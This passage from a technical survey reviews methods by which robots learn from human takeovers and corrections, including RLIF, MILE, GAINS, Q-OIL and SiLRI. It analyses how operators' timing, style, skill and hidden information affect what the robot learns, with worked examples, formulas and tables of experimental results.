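### Learning from the penalty alone

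RLIF is this kind of method, since its only reward is the penalty for a takeover. Its theory requires that people intervene at informative moments. Luo and colleagues assume that the operator has a reference value function $Q^{\text{ref}}$, a sense of how good each action is, and compares the robot's action $a_R$ with their own action $a_H$. If

$$Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a_H) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a_R) + \delta ,$$

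the operator takes over with probability $\beta$, and otherwise with probability $1-\beta$. The operator's judgement may be much better than their steering. The margin $\delta$ is a threshold, and a strict operator has a small one. The theory also assumes that $\beta$ is above one half and that the operator's own way of acting would not trigger a takeover.

Under these assumptions, Luo and colleagues prove that the learned policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

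$$\min\{V^*-V^{\text{ref}},\; V^*-V^{H}\} + \frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $V^*$ is the best achievable total reward, $V^{H}$ is what the operator would achieve alone, and $V^{\text{ref}}$ is what someone would achieve by acting on the operator's judgement. The error rate $\epsilon$ is how often the robot departs from those two ways of acting. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the last term is 0.5 for $\delta = 0.05$ and 5 for $\delta = 0.5$, on a scale where a perfect score is 100. A more tolerant operator therefore weakens the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only average reward, so it does not rule out a rare, severe accident.

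The probability $\beta$ does not appear in the bound, because slips that are equally likely everywhere don't change which action is best. But the formula has only one $\delta$, so it doesn't cover a team in which one person uses 0.05 and another 0.5. The rota example suggests that the robot would then prefer actions that both operators accept, even if $p$ is small. With $\beta = 0.95$, an action that only the strict operator objects to leads to a takeover at a rate of $0.05 + 0.9p$, compared with 0.05 for an action that both accept.

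In simulation, Luo and colleagues compared operators who intervened at mistakes with operators who intervened at random. The table gives average scores for three tasks: turning a pen in a robot hand, walking with simulated legs, and hopping with simulated legs. A score of 100 matches the performance of a reference expert, and each average covers operators of three skill levels.

| Task | RLIF, takeovers at mistakes | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
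|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 |
| Walking | 103.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 |
| Hopping | 108.5 | 90.9 | 48.7 |

Informative timing clearly helps. RLIF's results also got worse as Luo and colleagues made the operator's judgement less accurate. But RLIF still scored 90.9 on hopping with random takeovers, which carry no information about mistakes, so part of its success must have come from something else, perhaps its initial data or the experience gathered while the operator was in control.

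They then had a person supervise a real robot arm. It learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, succeeding every time after about 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95% of the time. RLIF can therefore work with natural human timing, but the researchers did not measure how late the takeovers came or compare different operators.

Teegavarapu and colleagues, who found that people tend to step in after progress has stalled, propose a different rule for simulated operators. It makes a takeover likely if

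$$V(s_t) - V(s_{t-n}) < \delta ,$$

where $V$ is the value of the robot's situation and $n$ is the number of steps over which the operator judges progress. They ranked six learning methods by their success with real people and with several kinds of simulated operator. The progress rule reproduced the human ranking exactly, and RLIF's rule agreed with it less well. Six methods make a short list, and the researchers had tuned $n$ and $\delta$ on human data. Still, RLIF's simulated results may say less about real supervision than its results on the physical arm. The progress rule also has a single $\delta$ for everyone, so it describes a typical operator and not a team that disagrees.

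Zhang and colleagues found a more practical limit when they used RLIF to train an agent to open a simulated cabinet, once with only the original penalty and once with an added reward for success. The two versions performed about equally for 3,000 steps, and then the original got rapidly worse. They attribute this to the agent having learned to avoid takeovers without any guidance towards the goal. Adding a reward for success solves this but brings back the problem with the work rota.

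### Estimating the decision to step in

MILE, the method of Korkmaz and Bıyık, tries to explain each takeover and each silence. In its model, an operator weighs the advantage of their own action over the one they expect from the robot against the effort $c$ of intervening. The method doesn't know what the operator would do or what they expect, so it trains one neural network for each. It also assumes that people choose an action more often the better it is, in such a way that

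$$\ln \pi_H(a\mid s) - \ln \pi_H(a'\mid s) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a') .$$

This lets the program use action probabilities, which it can learn from the log, instead of values that nobody has written down. Training adjusts the two networks until they predict when the operator took over and which action the operator then took. If the model predicts a takeover that doesn't happen, training changes its estimate of what the operator would have done or of what the operator expected the robot to do.

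The absence of an intervention is much better evidence that the robot is doing well when the operator finds it easy to intervene (a low $c$). If the operator's action has an advantage of 1, an operator with $c = 0$ intervenes 84% of the time, while one with $c = 2$ intervenes only 16% of the time.

The model can go wrong if it receives a pooled log. Suppose these two operators share the shifts equally. At an advantage of 1, they intervene half the time on average, like a single operator with $c = 1$. But at an advantage of 0, the pair intervenes 26% of the time and the single operator 16%, while at an advantage of 3, the pair intervenes 92% of the time and the single operator 98%. In the log, the pair looks like one person who is harder to predict, so the method would learn less from each decision to intervene or not than the two people revealed. Giving each operator a separate $c$ would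 be a natural solution, but Korkmaz and Bıyık set one value per task.

In simulation, MILE matched or beat the other methods after only 15 episodes. However, the simulated operators followed MILE's own model of when to intervene, which gives it an advantage. The test on a real robot arm is more convincing. A person supervised the arm's attempts to push an octagonal block through a matching hole. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each, while the competing imitation methods hardly improved.

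Ten people then supervised the same task. MILE predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than a rule that always predicts no takeover. Korkmaz and Bıyık trained a separate policy on each participant's data. The study therefore supports the model as a description of individual operators, but doesn't show what happens when one robot learns from all ten.

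MILE allows for random variation because its formula gives a probability rather than a fixed rule. It does not include a reaction delay, and its takeover model uses only the current state. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that it cannot represent an operator who waits to see whether the robot recovers. They assume operators can accurately predict what the robot will do, which is doubtful if the robot changes after every round of training.

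### Taking the timing away from the operator

In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan let a program called the gating agent decide when a person should take over. It estimates the long-term value of calling the operator and of leaving the robot alone, and chooses the better option. When called, the operator steers for four steps, then says whether the call was justified and whether this intervention went better than the last one. These answers train the gating agent. The robot receives a penalty of 1 for the step before each call and does not copy the operator's steering.

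The main benefit is that people can judge a takeover afterwards, without time pressure. Xue and colleagues argue that a program that copies when people take over would also copy the faults in their timing. In one of their examples, a program trained to imitate people's takeovers asked for help at a safe point on the road, probably because people had been overcautious near similar places.

They tested the method in a driving simulator with students who had little or no experience of it, and added random delays to the controls. The gating agent needed the operator's attention for 7,900 of 20,000 steps, whereas RLIF needed it for all of them. Its total safety cost in training, which counts collisions and departures from the road, was also lower, at 51 compared with 63. After training, its car completed 40% of the test routes, compared with 19% for RLIF's.

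However, the car's safety cost per test episode was higher, at 5.78 against 3.90 for RLIF. This may be partly because it drove further. Its reward per episode was also higher, and the safety cost per unit of reward was about the same for both methods. The difference in safety cost is also uncertain because each method had only three runs, with a large spread between them. The experiment is good evidence that the method works with random delay and makes better use of people's time, but not that it produces a safer driver.

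People judge only the calls for help that the gating agent makes, and nobody needs to watch the robot in between. They can report an unnecessary call, but they have no direct way to report a missed one. Lasting differences between operators also remain, since a strict operator will find more calls justified than a lenient one. If the gating agent learns from both, the shift schedule affects when it calls for help. Xue and colleagues list having only one human participant as a limitation of their work.

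In Lin and colleagues' work, the program that performs most of the rescues also decides when to take over and when to return control. Such a program applies the same standard every time, but someone still has to choose it.

### Planning for the bad outcomes

GAINS, the method that Zhang and colleagues built after measuring their two operators, leaves the timing to people and changes how the robot handles uncertainty. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates the average total reward that follows an action. GAINS estimates the whole distribution,

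$$\Pr(G = g \mid s,a) = \sum_{m} \Pr(m \mid s,a)\,\Pr(G = g \mid s,a,m),$$

where $G$ is the total reward and $m$ is a possible sequence of future takeovers. Two networks each represent the distribution by 25 numbers, from the worst outcomes to the best. Before the robot moves, its policy suggests several actions. GAINS averages the worst outcomes of each, up to a share $\tau$ of the distribution, and executes the action with the best result. Zhang and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the task.

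In the shelf example, an attempt earns −1 with probability $p$ and +1 otherwise. If $p$ is smaller than $\tau$, the average of the worst outcomes is

$$\frac{-p + (\tau - p)}{\tau} = 1 - \frac{2p}{\tau} .$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $\tau = 0.5$, this is −0.2, so a pessimistic robot leaves the edge alone, although the ordinary average is +0.4. Pessimism lowers the value of $p$ above which the robot leaves the edge alone from 0.5 to $\tau/2$, or 0.25. A strict operator therefore needs fewer shifts to influence the robot, but one shift in twenty is still too few, because the attempt is then worth 0.8 and the robot goes ahead.

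The size of the rewards also matters. Zhang and colleagues give 10 points for success and subtract 1 for a takeover. If each takeover ended the episode, as in the shelf example, a robot that maximizes its average reward would keep trying unless the strict operator covered more than 91% of the shifts. With $\tau = 0.5$, the threshold is 45%. In their experiments the robot could continue after a takeover and still succeed, so the penalty deters it even less.

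On a simulated task of pushing three boxes to their targets, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time, far more often than RLIF, even though Zhang and colleagues had given RLIF the same reward for success. When they removed the pessimistic choice of actions from GAINS, success fell by 13.4% and safety violations during training rose by 28 on average. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and plugging in a USB connector, GAINS passed 90% success within an hour. RLIF did poorly with the connector. Zhang and colleagues think this was because the operators, who could not see the connector well, took over late or inaccurately.

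In the simulations, people chose when to intervene but a trained program supplied the corrections, so timing was the main human imperfection. For the two hardest tasks, including the boxes, the researchers had trained that program with GAINS, so its corrections may have suited GAINS better than the other methods. The researchers also did not vary how inconsistent the timing was. The spread in the estimated rewards comes from the robot's own failures as well as from the operators, and a method that handles spread well could perform better for either reason.

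GAINS does not distinguish between an operator who reacts late and two operators who disagree. Both widen the range of observed outcomes and make it more cautious. This is a sensible response to random delay. When the disagreement is lasting, the extra caution protects people if the strict operator is right but makes the robot less useful if the lenient one is. The distribution of rewards does not show which operator is right.

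## Operators who correct the robot in different ways

Two operators who take over at the same moment may still steer differently. Sometimes both are right, as when the arm can carry the jar past a kettle on either side and each operator chooses a side by habit. Sometimes one operator steers badly and bumps the kettle, or needs three attempts to get around it. Two different corrections $a_1$ and $a_2$ differ in style if they are equally good ($Q(s,a_1)=Q(s,a_2)$), and in skill if one has a lower value.

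The log does not contain these values. It holds different actions for the same observation whether the operators differ in skill, differ in style, or one of them acted on a fact that the robot's sensors miss. But the robot should favour the better operator if they differ in skill, whereas if they differ in style it can follow any of them, as long as it doesn't mix them.

### Left, right or into the obstacle

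Suppose an obstacle ahead of the robot fills the positions from −0.5 to 0.5. One operator always passes it on the left, at −1, and another always passes it on the right, at +1. If a share $q$ of the corrections goes left, a policy that copies them with squared error chooses the position $a$ that minimises

$$q\,(a+1)^2 + (1-q)\,(a-1)^2 ,$$

which is $a = 1-2q$. With equal shares this is 0, the centre of the obstacle. If 70% of the corrections go left, it is −0.4, which is still inside. The robot has an accident that neither operator ever demonstrated.

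The average clears the obstacle only if more than three quarters of the corrections go to the same side. If 80% go left, the robot passes at −0.6, only 0.1 from the obstacle, whereas both operators kept 0.5 away. Minimising the absolute error instead of the squared error gives the median, which is −1 if 70% of the corrections go left. If the corrections are split equally, however, every position from −1 to 1 has the same absolute error, so minimising it does not keep the robot out of the middle. A robot that learns only from takeover penalties avoids this problem because it never copies the operator's steering.

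The imitation route can also avoid the average if the policy can represent several peaks, or modes. Such a policy gives each action a probability, for example

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid o) = w\,N(a;\,-1,\sigma^2) + (1-w)\,N(a;\,1,\sigma^2),$$

where $N$ is a bell curve with the stated centre and spread, and $w$ is the weight of the left-hand one. Training makes the logged corrections as probable as possible. With 70% of them on the left, it sets $w$ to 0.7, and the robot goes left in 70% of its attempts and right in the rest. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, the obstacle begins five standard deviations from either peak, so the robot almost never hits it. A random policy with only one peak doesn't solve the problem. Fitted to the same corrections, a single bell curve has its centre at −0.4 and a spread of 0.92, and puts the robot inside the obstacle 38% of the time.

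A policy with two peaks can still fail if it switches sides during the approach. Suppose, as a worst case, that the robot approaches in ten steps, and at each step it picks a side at random and moves 0.1 in that direction. It clears the obstacle only if it picks the same side at least eight times, which happens in 11% of attempts. Once a real robot has drifted to the left, its observations usually resemble those from the left-hand detours, so a well-trained policy continues to the left. The policy can still switch sides when the observation does not show which side the robot has already chosen. A policy that remembers its recent actions, or issues many motor commands at once, can keep to one side for longer.

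### When the next person does it differently

Robomimic, a public set of simulated manipulation tasks from 2021, includes demonstrations by six people whose proficiency was graded "better", "okay" or "worse". *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in the robomimic experiments, policies trained on one proficient person's demonstrations could do better than policies trained on a much larger set from a mixed group. Because the group included weaker demonstrators, we can't tell from this result whether the difference came from style or skill.

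Gandhi and colleagues studied what happens when people teach a robot one after another. They trained a base policy on one person's demonstrations, then added a second person's and retrained it. For the nut task (placing a square nut on a peg), they added 50 robomimic demonstrations to a base of 50. For the hammer task (opening a drawer and putting a hammer inside), they added only 5 to a base of 25. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

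| Added demonstrations | Nut, all added | Nut, filtered | Hammer, all added | Hammer, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 38.7 | – | 24.7 | – |
| Person 1 | 54.3 | 61.0 | 38.0 | 39.7 |
| Person 2 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 33.3 | 32.7 |
| Person 3 | 37.3 | 42.7 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Person 4 | 27.3 | 37.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

In the nut task, person 1 had also supplied the base demonstrations, so the gain came from more data in the same style. Person 4's data made the policy worse even though it doubled the training set. In the hammer task, five demonstrations by the wrong person cut the success rate from about 25% to 4%. Gandhi and colleagues explain that the new policy follows the base demonstrations for most of the movement but copies the new operator in a few places, like a robot that sets off to the left of an obstacle and then turns right.

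The filtered columns show what happened when the researchers removed conflicting actions first. To find the conflicts, they train five networks on the base demonstrations. Where the five disagree strongly, the situation is unfamiliar, and any new action counts as compatible because the policy still has something to learn there. In familiar situations, the compatibility of an action $a$ is

$$M = 1 - \min\!\left(\frac{(\pi_{\text{base}}(s)-a)^2}{\lambda},\;1\right),$$

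where $\lambda$ sets how large a difference is acceptable. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the value for the nut task, a base policy that passes the obstacle at −1 gives a compatibility of 0.975 to a correction of −0.9 and of 0 to a correction of +1.

Filtering helped in most cases. Gandhi and colleagues write that it left the policy at least as good as the base policy, but in their own results for the hammer task, the filtered data of persons 3 and 4 still gave scores of 12% and 4%, far below the base. The measure compares new actions only with the first person's, so it would discard a newcomer's technique even if it were better. The researchers acknowledge that it assumes the first person's preferences are the right ones.

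They then used the measure to guide people giving demonstrations. Participants first watched five examples in the base style. During their own demonstration, an indicator turned green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. If incompatible steps exceeded 5% of the usual length, the program rejected the demonstration and showed the three worst passages next to similar moments from the base data. In a simulated task with a round nut, five of the eight people without this guidance made the policy worse than the base, compared with two of the eight who had it.

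The clearest conflict of style arose when a real robot arm had to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. The base demonstrator always tilted the pan forward, and the policy succeeded 60% of the time. Four new people then gave five demonstrations each without guidance, and the average success rate fell to 30%. One of them tilted the pan sideways, and the resulting policy moved sideways, then forward, and failed. The newcomers' demonstrations were shorter on average than the base demonstrator's (264 steps against 307), so clumsiness probably doesn't explain the drop. When the same four people demonstrated with guidance, the average rose to 85%. Everyone did the guided part second, so practice may account for some of the gain.

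These results come from complete demonstrations, and takeovers may cause less conflict. In a smaller test with the round nut, Gandhi and colleagues had four operators correct the robot as in HG-DAgger. The base policy succeeded 13.3% of the time. Training on each operator's corrections raised the success rate to between 18% and 33%, whether or not the operator had received guidance. The researchers think this is because the robot needed help only at a few critical moments, such as picking up the nut. An operator who intervenes only then has less opportunity to impose a different style on the rest of the movement. A test with four people and one task is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that experiments with full demonstrations exaggerate the problem for robots that learn from takeovers.

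### Policies with several modes in practice

A policy with several modes should in theory handle the left-right problem, but Gandhi and colleagues found that it did not resolve the conflict. They trained a network with two peaks, one for each person. Its success rate on the nut task was 23.3% with the base data alone and 10.0% after they added person 4's demonstrations. The success rate of a network with memory fell from 30.7% to 10.7%. The two-peaked network also did worse than the ordinary one in most other cases. It may have needed more than a few dozen demonstrations, since it has to learn both how to do the task in each style and how often each style occurs.

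A newer kind of policy did better on a larger dataset. In *MimicGen*, Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023) trained a real arm to stack one block on another from 200 automatically generated demonstrations. A recurrent network, which has memory, succeeded in 36% of 50 trials, while Diffusion Policy succeeded in 76%. Diffusion Policy starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of movements, and it can represent several different movements for the same observation. However, all the demonstrations derived from ten originals and contained slow connecting movements that are hard to imitate, so the experiment doesn't show that Diffusion Policy can keep different operators' styles apart.

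### Learning each person's errors

Differences in skill need a different remedy. In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues assume that a person makes similar mistakes from one task to the next, so a program can learn these mistakes and correct for them. Their participants taught a simulated car to reach a large orange ball without hitting obstacles. As in DAgger, the car drove by itself while the person turned a steering wheel to show what it should have done.

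Before the experiment proper, 76 other people had provided this kind of steering for the same set of recorded drives. For these drives, a path planner had already calculated the correct steering. A neural network $f$ then learned to replace the steering $a_{H,t}$ of person $k$ at time $t$ with

$$\hat a_t = a_{H,t} + f(z_t, w_k),$$

where $z_t$ summarises the person's steering shortly before and after that moment, and $w_k$ is an embedding, a short list of numbers that describes the person's habits. For a new person, the researchers leave the network unchanged and adjust only $w_k$ until it fits that person's steering on the recorded drives. Someone who turns too late and too far therefore receives a different adjustment from someone who turns too little.

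The adjustment brought the steering of 42 new participants 37.6% closer to the correct values on the recorded drives. Each participant then trained three cars in random order, one with MIND MELD, one with DAgger and one by having it copy complete demonstrations. The MIND MELD car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as the DAgger car and 2.6 times as often as the car that copied demonstrations. Every attempt ended either at the ball or in a collision, so the MIND MELD car also crashed less often. Its advantage over the DAgger car tended to be larger for people who steered late (correlation 0.36).

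This is better evidence about operator differences than most robot studies offer, because 42 people each tried all three methods. MIND MELD needs a set of practice tasks with known answers, and it assumes that a person's habits don't change, which is doubtful for an operator who works with the same robot for months. It also treats the planner's route as the only correct one, so if the planner passes an obstacle on the left, a person who competently passes it on the right is counted as making a large mistake. The method is therefore suited to differences in skill, but could erase harmless differences in style. Schrum and colleagues trained a separate car for each participant, so they did not test whether the adjusted steering of several people would agree well enough to train one car.

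### How good are corrections?

Operators know the task better than an untrained robot, but their individual movements may not be much better than the robot's. Teegavarapu and colleagues examined about 40,000 steps in which their eight participants controlled the simulated arm. They trained a reference agent for each task and used its estimate $Q^*$ of each action's value to compare the human's action with the robot's. Depending on the participant, the human action had the higher value in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

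A second measure converts the values of actions into time. In a task that gives a reward only on completion, an action that leaves the robot $n$ steps from finishing is worth about $\gamma^n$, so the values of two actions show how much longer one takes than the other. By this measure, corrective actions took on average 3.16 times as long to reach the goal as the best action, compared with 1.91 times for complete human demonstrations. In 30.1% of the takeovers, the operator left the arm further from the goal than before.

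These figures depend on the reference agent, which has its own way of doing the task. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that their trained robots often preferred different actions from the operators, although both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. They attribute this to tasks having several solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. An agent that learned to grasp from the left has little experience of grasping from the right and may undervalue it. Some of the operators' apparent lack of skill may therefore be a difference in style. The operators also steered a simulated arm using two camera views and a hand controller, which probably made them clumsier than they would be with a familiar machine.

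### A thousand copies of ten demonstrations

Demonstrations from less skilled people do not necessarily produce a worse policy. MimicGen takes ten human demonstrations of a task and cuts each one into sections, such as grasping a nut and placing it on a peg. It then moves the objects to new positions, shifts and rotates the recorded movements to match, and has the simulated arm carry them out. It repeats this until it has 1,000 successful attempts, and keeps only those.

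Mandlekar and colleagues used this method on the square nut task from robomimic, with ten demonstrations from a "better", an "okay" or a "worse" operator. Policies trained on the resulting data succeeded 90.7%, 90.0% and 90.7% of the time, so the operator's skill made no visible difference. When the nut and the peg could start anywhere in a much larger area, the success rates were 73.3%, 64.0% and 59.3%. The gap was smaller for policies that received exact object positions instead of camera images, which succeeded 80.7%, 82.0% and 76.7% of the time.

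Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that a large dataset may reduce the harm from poor demonstrations. Keeping only successful attempts probably helped too, because it removes movements that work only by luck. A log of takeovers contains bad corrections along with good ones unless someone checks what happened afterwards. Each dataset also came from a single operator, so the experiment did not test what happens when operators correct the robot in different ways, which caused the problem in Gandhi and colleagues' work. A thousand detours around an obstacle by one clumsy operator who always goes left still teach the robot to go left, whereas 500 generated on each side from two experts would average to a path through the obstacle.

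### Using corrections as guidance

If corrections are only slightly better than the robot's own actions, copying them exactly limits what the robot can achieve. Q-OIL, the method that Teegavarapu and colleagues developed from their measurements, treats a correction as a suggestion worth trying. It gives the robot a small bonus $b$ for each step the operator controlled, in addition to the reward for completing the task.

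A bonus of this kind could make mistakes attractive, as the high value of rescues did for HACO's car without its takeover penalty. With $b = 0.025$, a takeover that lasts 20 steps brings in about 0.46 after discounting, when completing the task is worth 1. To keep the bonus away from the mistake that caused the takeover, Q-OIL uses two value estimates. The task estimate $Q_{\text{task}}$ uses only the real reward. The optimistic estimate adds the bonus for the current step and takes everything that follows from the task estimate:

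$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) = r + b\,I + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'),$$

where $I$ is 1 if the operator was in control, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and the robot's next action. The policy chooses actions with a high optimistic value, and a small extra term encourages it to imitate the corrections. A corrective action therefore gains 0.025 and the mistake before it gains nothing.

Early in training, the robot has rarely completed the task, so all task values are close to zero and the bonus determines which action it prefers. Later, differences in task value outweigh the bonus. An action that finishes in 20 steps is worth about 0.82 and one that needs 63 steps about 0.53, so a bonus of 0.025 can't make the slow correction look better. The robot can also settle on one style. If it has learned that passing an obstacle on either side is good and going through the middle is bad, it gains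 nothing by averaging the two sides.

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested the two-estimate design in simulation with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. As the bonus grew, success stayed stable with two estimates but fell with one. They also replaced the human operator with programs of different skill. With perfect corrections, most methods learned well, including plain copying. As the corrections got worse, Q-OIL's advantage increased. In a study with four people and two simulated tasks, Q-OIL again did better than the other methods. On a two-armed robot, it put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of trials, while a method that combined reinforcement learning with copying never succeeded. One person supervised each of the three tasks on a single real arm. These results support using Q-OIL to cope with poor corrections, but they provide little evidence about one robot learning from several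 people.

SiLRI, the method from *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, varies how closely the robot must follow the operator. A separate network learns the average human action $\beta(s)$ in each state and the spread $\sigma_\beta(s)$ around it. The policy minimises

$$\frac{1}{\lambda(s)+1}\Big[-Q(s,\pi_\theta(s)) + \lambda(s)\,\lVert \pi_\theta(s)-\beta(s)\rVert^2\Big].$$

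The weight $\lambda(s)$ rises while the squared distance between the two actions exceeds $\kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s) + 0.1$, where $\kappa$ is the number of action dimensions, and falls when the distance is below that threshold. The robot therefore has to stay close to people's actions in states where they always act the same way, but it can depart from them and follow its own value estimates where their actions vary.

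In the left-right example there is only one dimension, so $\kappa$ is 1. If half the corrections go each way, the average is 0, the spread is 1, and the limit on squared distance is 1.1. Both −1 and +1 are within this limit, so the robot may choose either side. If 70% go left, the average is −0.4 and the limit is about 1.02. The left-hand route at −1 has a squared distance of 0.36 and is still allowed, but the right-hand route at +1 has a squared distance of 1.96 and is not. SiLRI therefore allows the majority's style and pushes the robot away from the minority's, even though both are safe.

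A large spread can also mean that people found the movement difficult. In one of the eight tasks, an arm had to hang a decorative knot on a small hook. Operators picked up the knot in similar ways but varied a lot when they had to move precisely. SiLRI reached a stable success rate of 100% after an hour, while HG-DAgger dropped to 40% as it copied more and more imperfect corrections. Whatever the cause of the spread, SiLRI gives the robot more freedom, which is sensible as long as the robot can find a better movement. But mistakes may also have serious consequences in a movement that people find difficult. And if every operator makes the same error, the spread is small and SiLRI holds the robot close to that error.

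The researchers compared a skilled and an unskilled operator on a task in which the arm pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The skilled operator needed 99 steps per episode and the unskilled operator 125. Near the end of an hour's training, SiLRI succeeded about 74% of the time on average, with little difference between the operators. HG-DAgger averaged 63%, with a lower confidence bound of 40%. This is weak evidence because there was only one training run per person, and neither robot learned from both operators. In a different task, closing a rubbish bin, a robot with a fixed weight of 0.5 learned just as quickly at first but got worse as it received more imperfect corrections, which supports using a variable weight.

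### What the reward must supply

Both methods rely on the reward to keep the robot from repeating its operators' mistakes. When corrections are split equally between −1 and +1, SiLRI's limit allows both, but it also allows 0, where the robot hits the obstacle. Only the value estimate can rule out 0, and only if a collision lowers the robot's reward. If the collision ends the attempt, the robot loses the reward for success, and that may be enough. But if the obstacle is a vase that the robot can knock over and still reach its goal, a reward for arrival does not reflect the damage.

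SiLRI's reward can favour a faster route that causes damage. The robot receives 10 points for success and loses 0.05 at every other step, with a discount factor of 0.97. A careful 50-step route is worth about 0.96 at the start, while a 40-step shortcut that knocks over the vase is worth about 1.89. The operator's corrections would show the careful route, but SiLRI lets the robot ignore them in states where operators disagree. Q-OIL's task reward is only a point for completion, so it doesn't penalise damage either. For either method to learn safe behaviour, someone has to add a penalty for damage or count a damaging attempt as a failure.

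The reward signal must also be accurate. In both projects, on at least some tasks, a classifier uses camera images to decide whether the real arm has succeeded. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* warns that even a classifier with 95% precision before training can make many mistakes once the robot starts exploring. The operator therefore corrects the classifier's mistakes with a foot pedal, and the program retrains the classifier during the session. This makes the operator's judgement part of the reward, so two operators who disagree about whether a knot hangs properly will teach the robot different goals, even if it copes well with differences in how they steer it.

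Finally, the robot must succeed often enough to learn which actions lead to the reward. SiLRI starts with 20 complete demonstrations, and its operators carry out the whole task in the first three to five episodes. Even with this help, HIL-SERL and ConRFT, which rely more on the robot's own experience, never hung the knot without assistance. The robot also has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad. To limit this exploration, the researchers in both projects restricted the space in which the real arms could move while learning.

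## When the operator sees a danger the robot cannot sense

A single operator who is right every time can also give different corrections for the same observation. Suppose a delivery robot repeatedly passes a storeroom doorway in a hospital corridor, and in one pass out of ten, someone inside is about to step out. The operator stands across the corridor, can see into the room, and brakes only when someone is coming. The robot's camera faces straight ahead and records the same wall and door frame every time. By the time a person appears in the picture, it is too late for the robot to stop.

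The operator is following a perfect rule, but in the robot's log the braking looks like chance.

### Two situations with one observation

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, define this case exactly. Let $f_R$ turn the state of the world into the robot's observation and $f_H$ turn it into the operator's. The problem exists if there are two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ with

$$f_R(s_1) = f_R(s_2) \quad\text{and}\quad \pi_H(\cdot\mid f_H(s_1)) \neq \pi_H(\cdot\mid f_H(s_2)).$$

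The robot receives the same observation in two states where the operator acts differently. A policy that depends only on that observation has to treat the two states alike, so it cannot match the operator in both.

The robot can in principle copy the operator perfectly if the operator's extra information never changes what the operator does, or if the robot can already infer that information from its own observation. For example, the operator can also see the storeroom's colour and the robot can't, but this does no harm because the colour has no effect on the braking.

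In the kitchen example, the robot could safely follow either the cautious or the bold operator. Here, it should brake on some passes and keep driving on the others.

### What a copy of the operator does

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that a learner in this position copies the operator's average behaviour. The proof is short. Call the hidden variable $h$, and suppose the operator sees it in addition to everything the robot observes. A policy trained to make the operator's actions as probable as possible minimises

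$$-\sum_{o_R} P(o_R)\sum_h P(h\mid o_R)\sum_a \pi_H(a\mid o_R,h)\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid o_R).$$

The robot's policy appears only inside the logarithm, and the logarithm does not contain $h$. The sum over $h$ therefore affects only the operator's probabilities, which combine into

$$\bar\pi(a\mid o_R) = \sum_h P(h\mid o_R)\,\pi_H(a\mid o_R,h).$$

For each observation, training now minimises $-\sum_a \bar\pi(a\mid o_R)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o_R)$. By Gibbs' inequality, this is smallest when $\pi_\theta$ equals $\bar\pi$. A perfectly trained policy therefore takes each action as often as the operator does on average for that observation, regardless of the hidden variable's current value.

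At the doorway, the policy brakes with 10% probability, whether or not anyone is coming. A policy trained with squared error instead averages the actions, so it brakes at a tenth of full force on every pass.

Averaging the demonstrations can also make a robot avoid obstacles that aren't there. Osa and colleagues give the example of a person who moves around an obstacle that the robot does not observe. The robot learns to make a similar detour even when the way is clear. If the obstacle was present in 30% of the demonstrations and the person moved one metre to the side each time, a policy trained with squared error moves 30 centimetres to the side on every trip, which may not be enough to avoid the obstacle when it is present.

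### A hazard in one pass out of ten

The table gives results for several kinds of robot in the corridor example, assuming that stopping always prevents the collision. The last column gives the average cost per pass if a stop costs 1 and a collision costs 100.

| Who decides | Passes with a collision | Passes with a needless stop | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | 0% | 0% | 0.1 |
| Clone that picks actions at random with the learned probabilities | 9% | 9% | 9.1 |
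| Clone that always takes its likeliest action | 10% | 0% | 10 |
| Blocker with a threshold below 0.1 | 0% | 90% | 1 |
| Blocker with a threshold above 0.1 | 10% | 0% | 10 |
| Agent trained on the true costs | 0% | 90% | 1 |

The clone that brakes at random meets a hazard in 10% of passes and fails to brake in nine out of ten of those, so it fails to brake for a hazard in 9% of all passes. The clone that takes its most likely action never brakes, although it has learned the operator's average behaviour without error. The blocker gives every pass a score of 0.1, so it stops either all of them or none.

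No robot with this camera can do better than trade collisions against needless stops. If it brakes with probability $q$ and a collision costs $C$ times as much as a stop, the average cost per pass is

$$q + 0.1\,(1-q)\,C .$$

This is a straight line in $q$, so the best choice is always at one end. The robot should stop every time if a collision is more than ten times as bad as a stop, and never if it is less. If the hazard were present in only one pass in 1,000, the threshold would be 1,000 times as bad. Imitation sets $q$ to the frequency of the hazard regardless of $C$, so the clone brakes in 10% of passes whether a collision would scratch the paint or kill someone.

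Researchers call the loss from copying a better-informed teacher the imitation gap. Weihs and colleagues use the term for the difference between the teacher's policy and the learner's, and Mammadov and colleagues measure it as the difference in performance. In the corridor, the randomly braking clone's penalty per pass is 9.0 higher than the operator's. Only 0.9 of this is unavoidable for a robot that cannot see into the room, because a robot that always stops has a penalty of 1, which is 0.9 more than the operator's. The other 8.1 comes from imitating the operator instead of always stopping.

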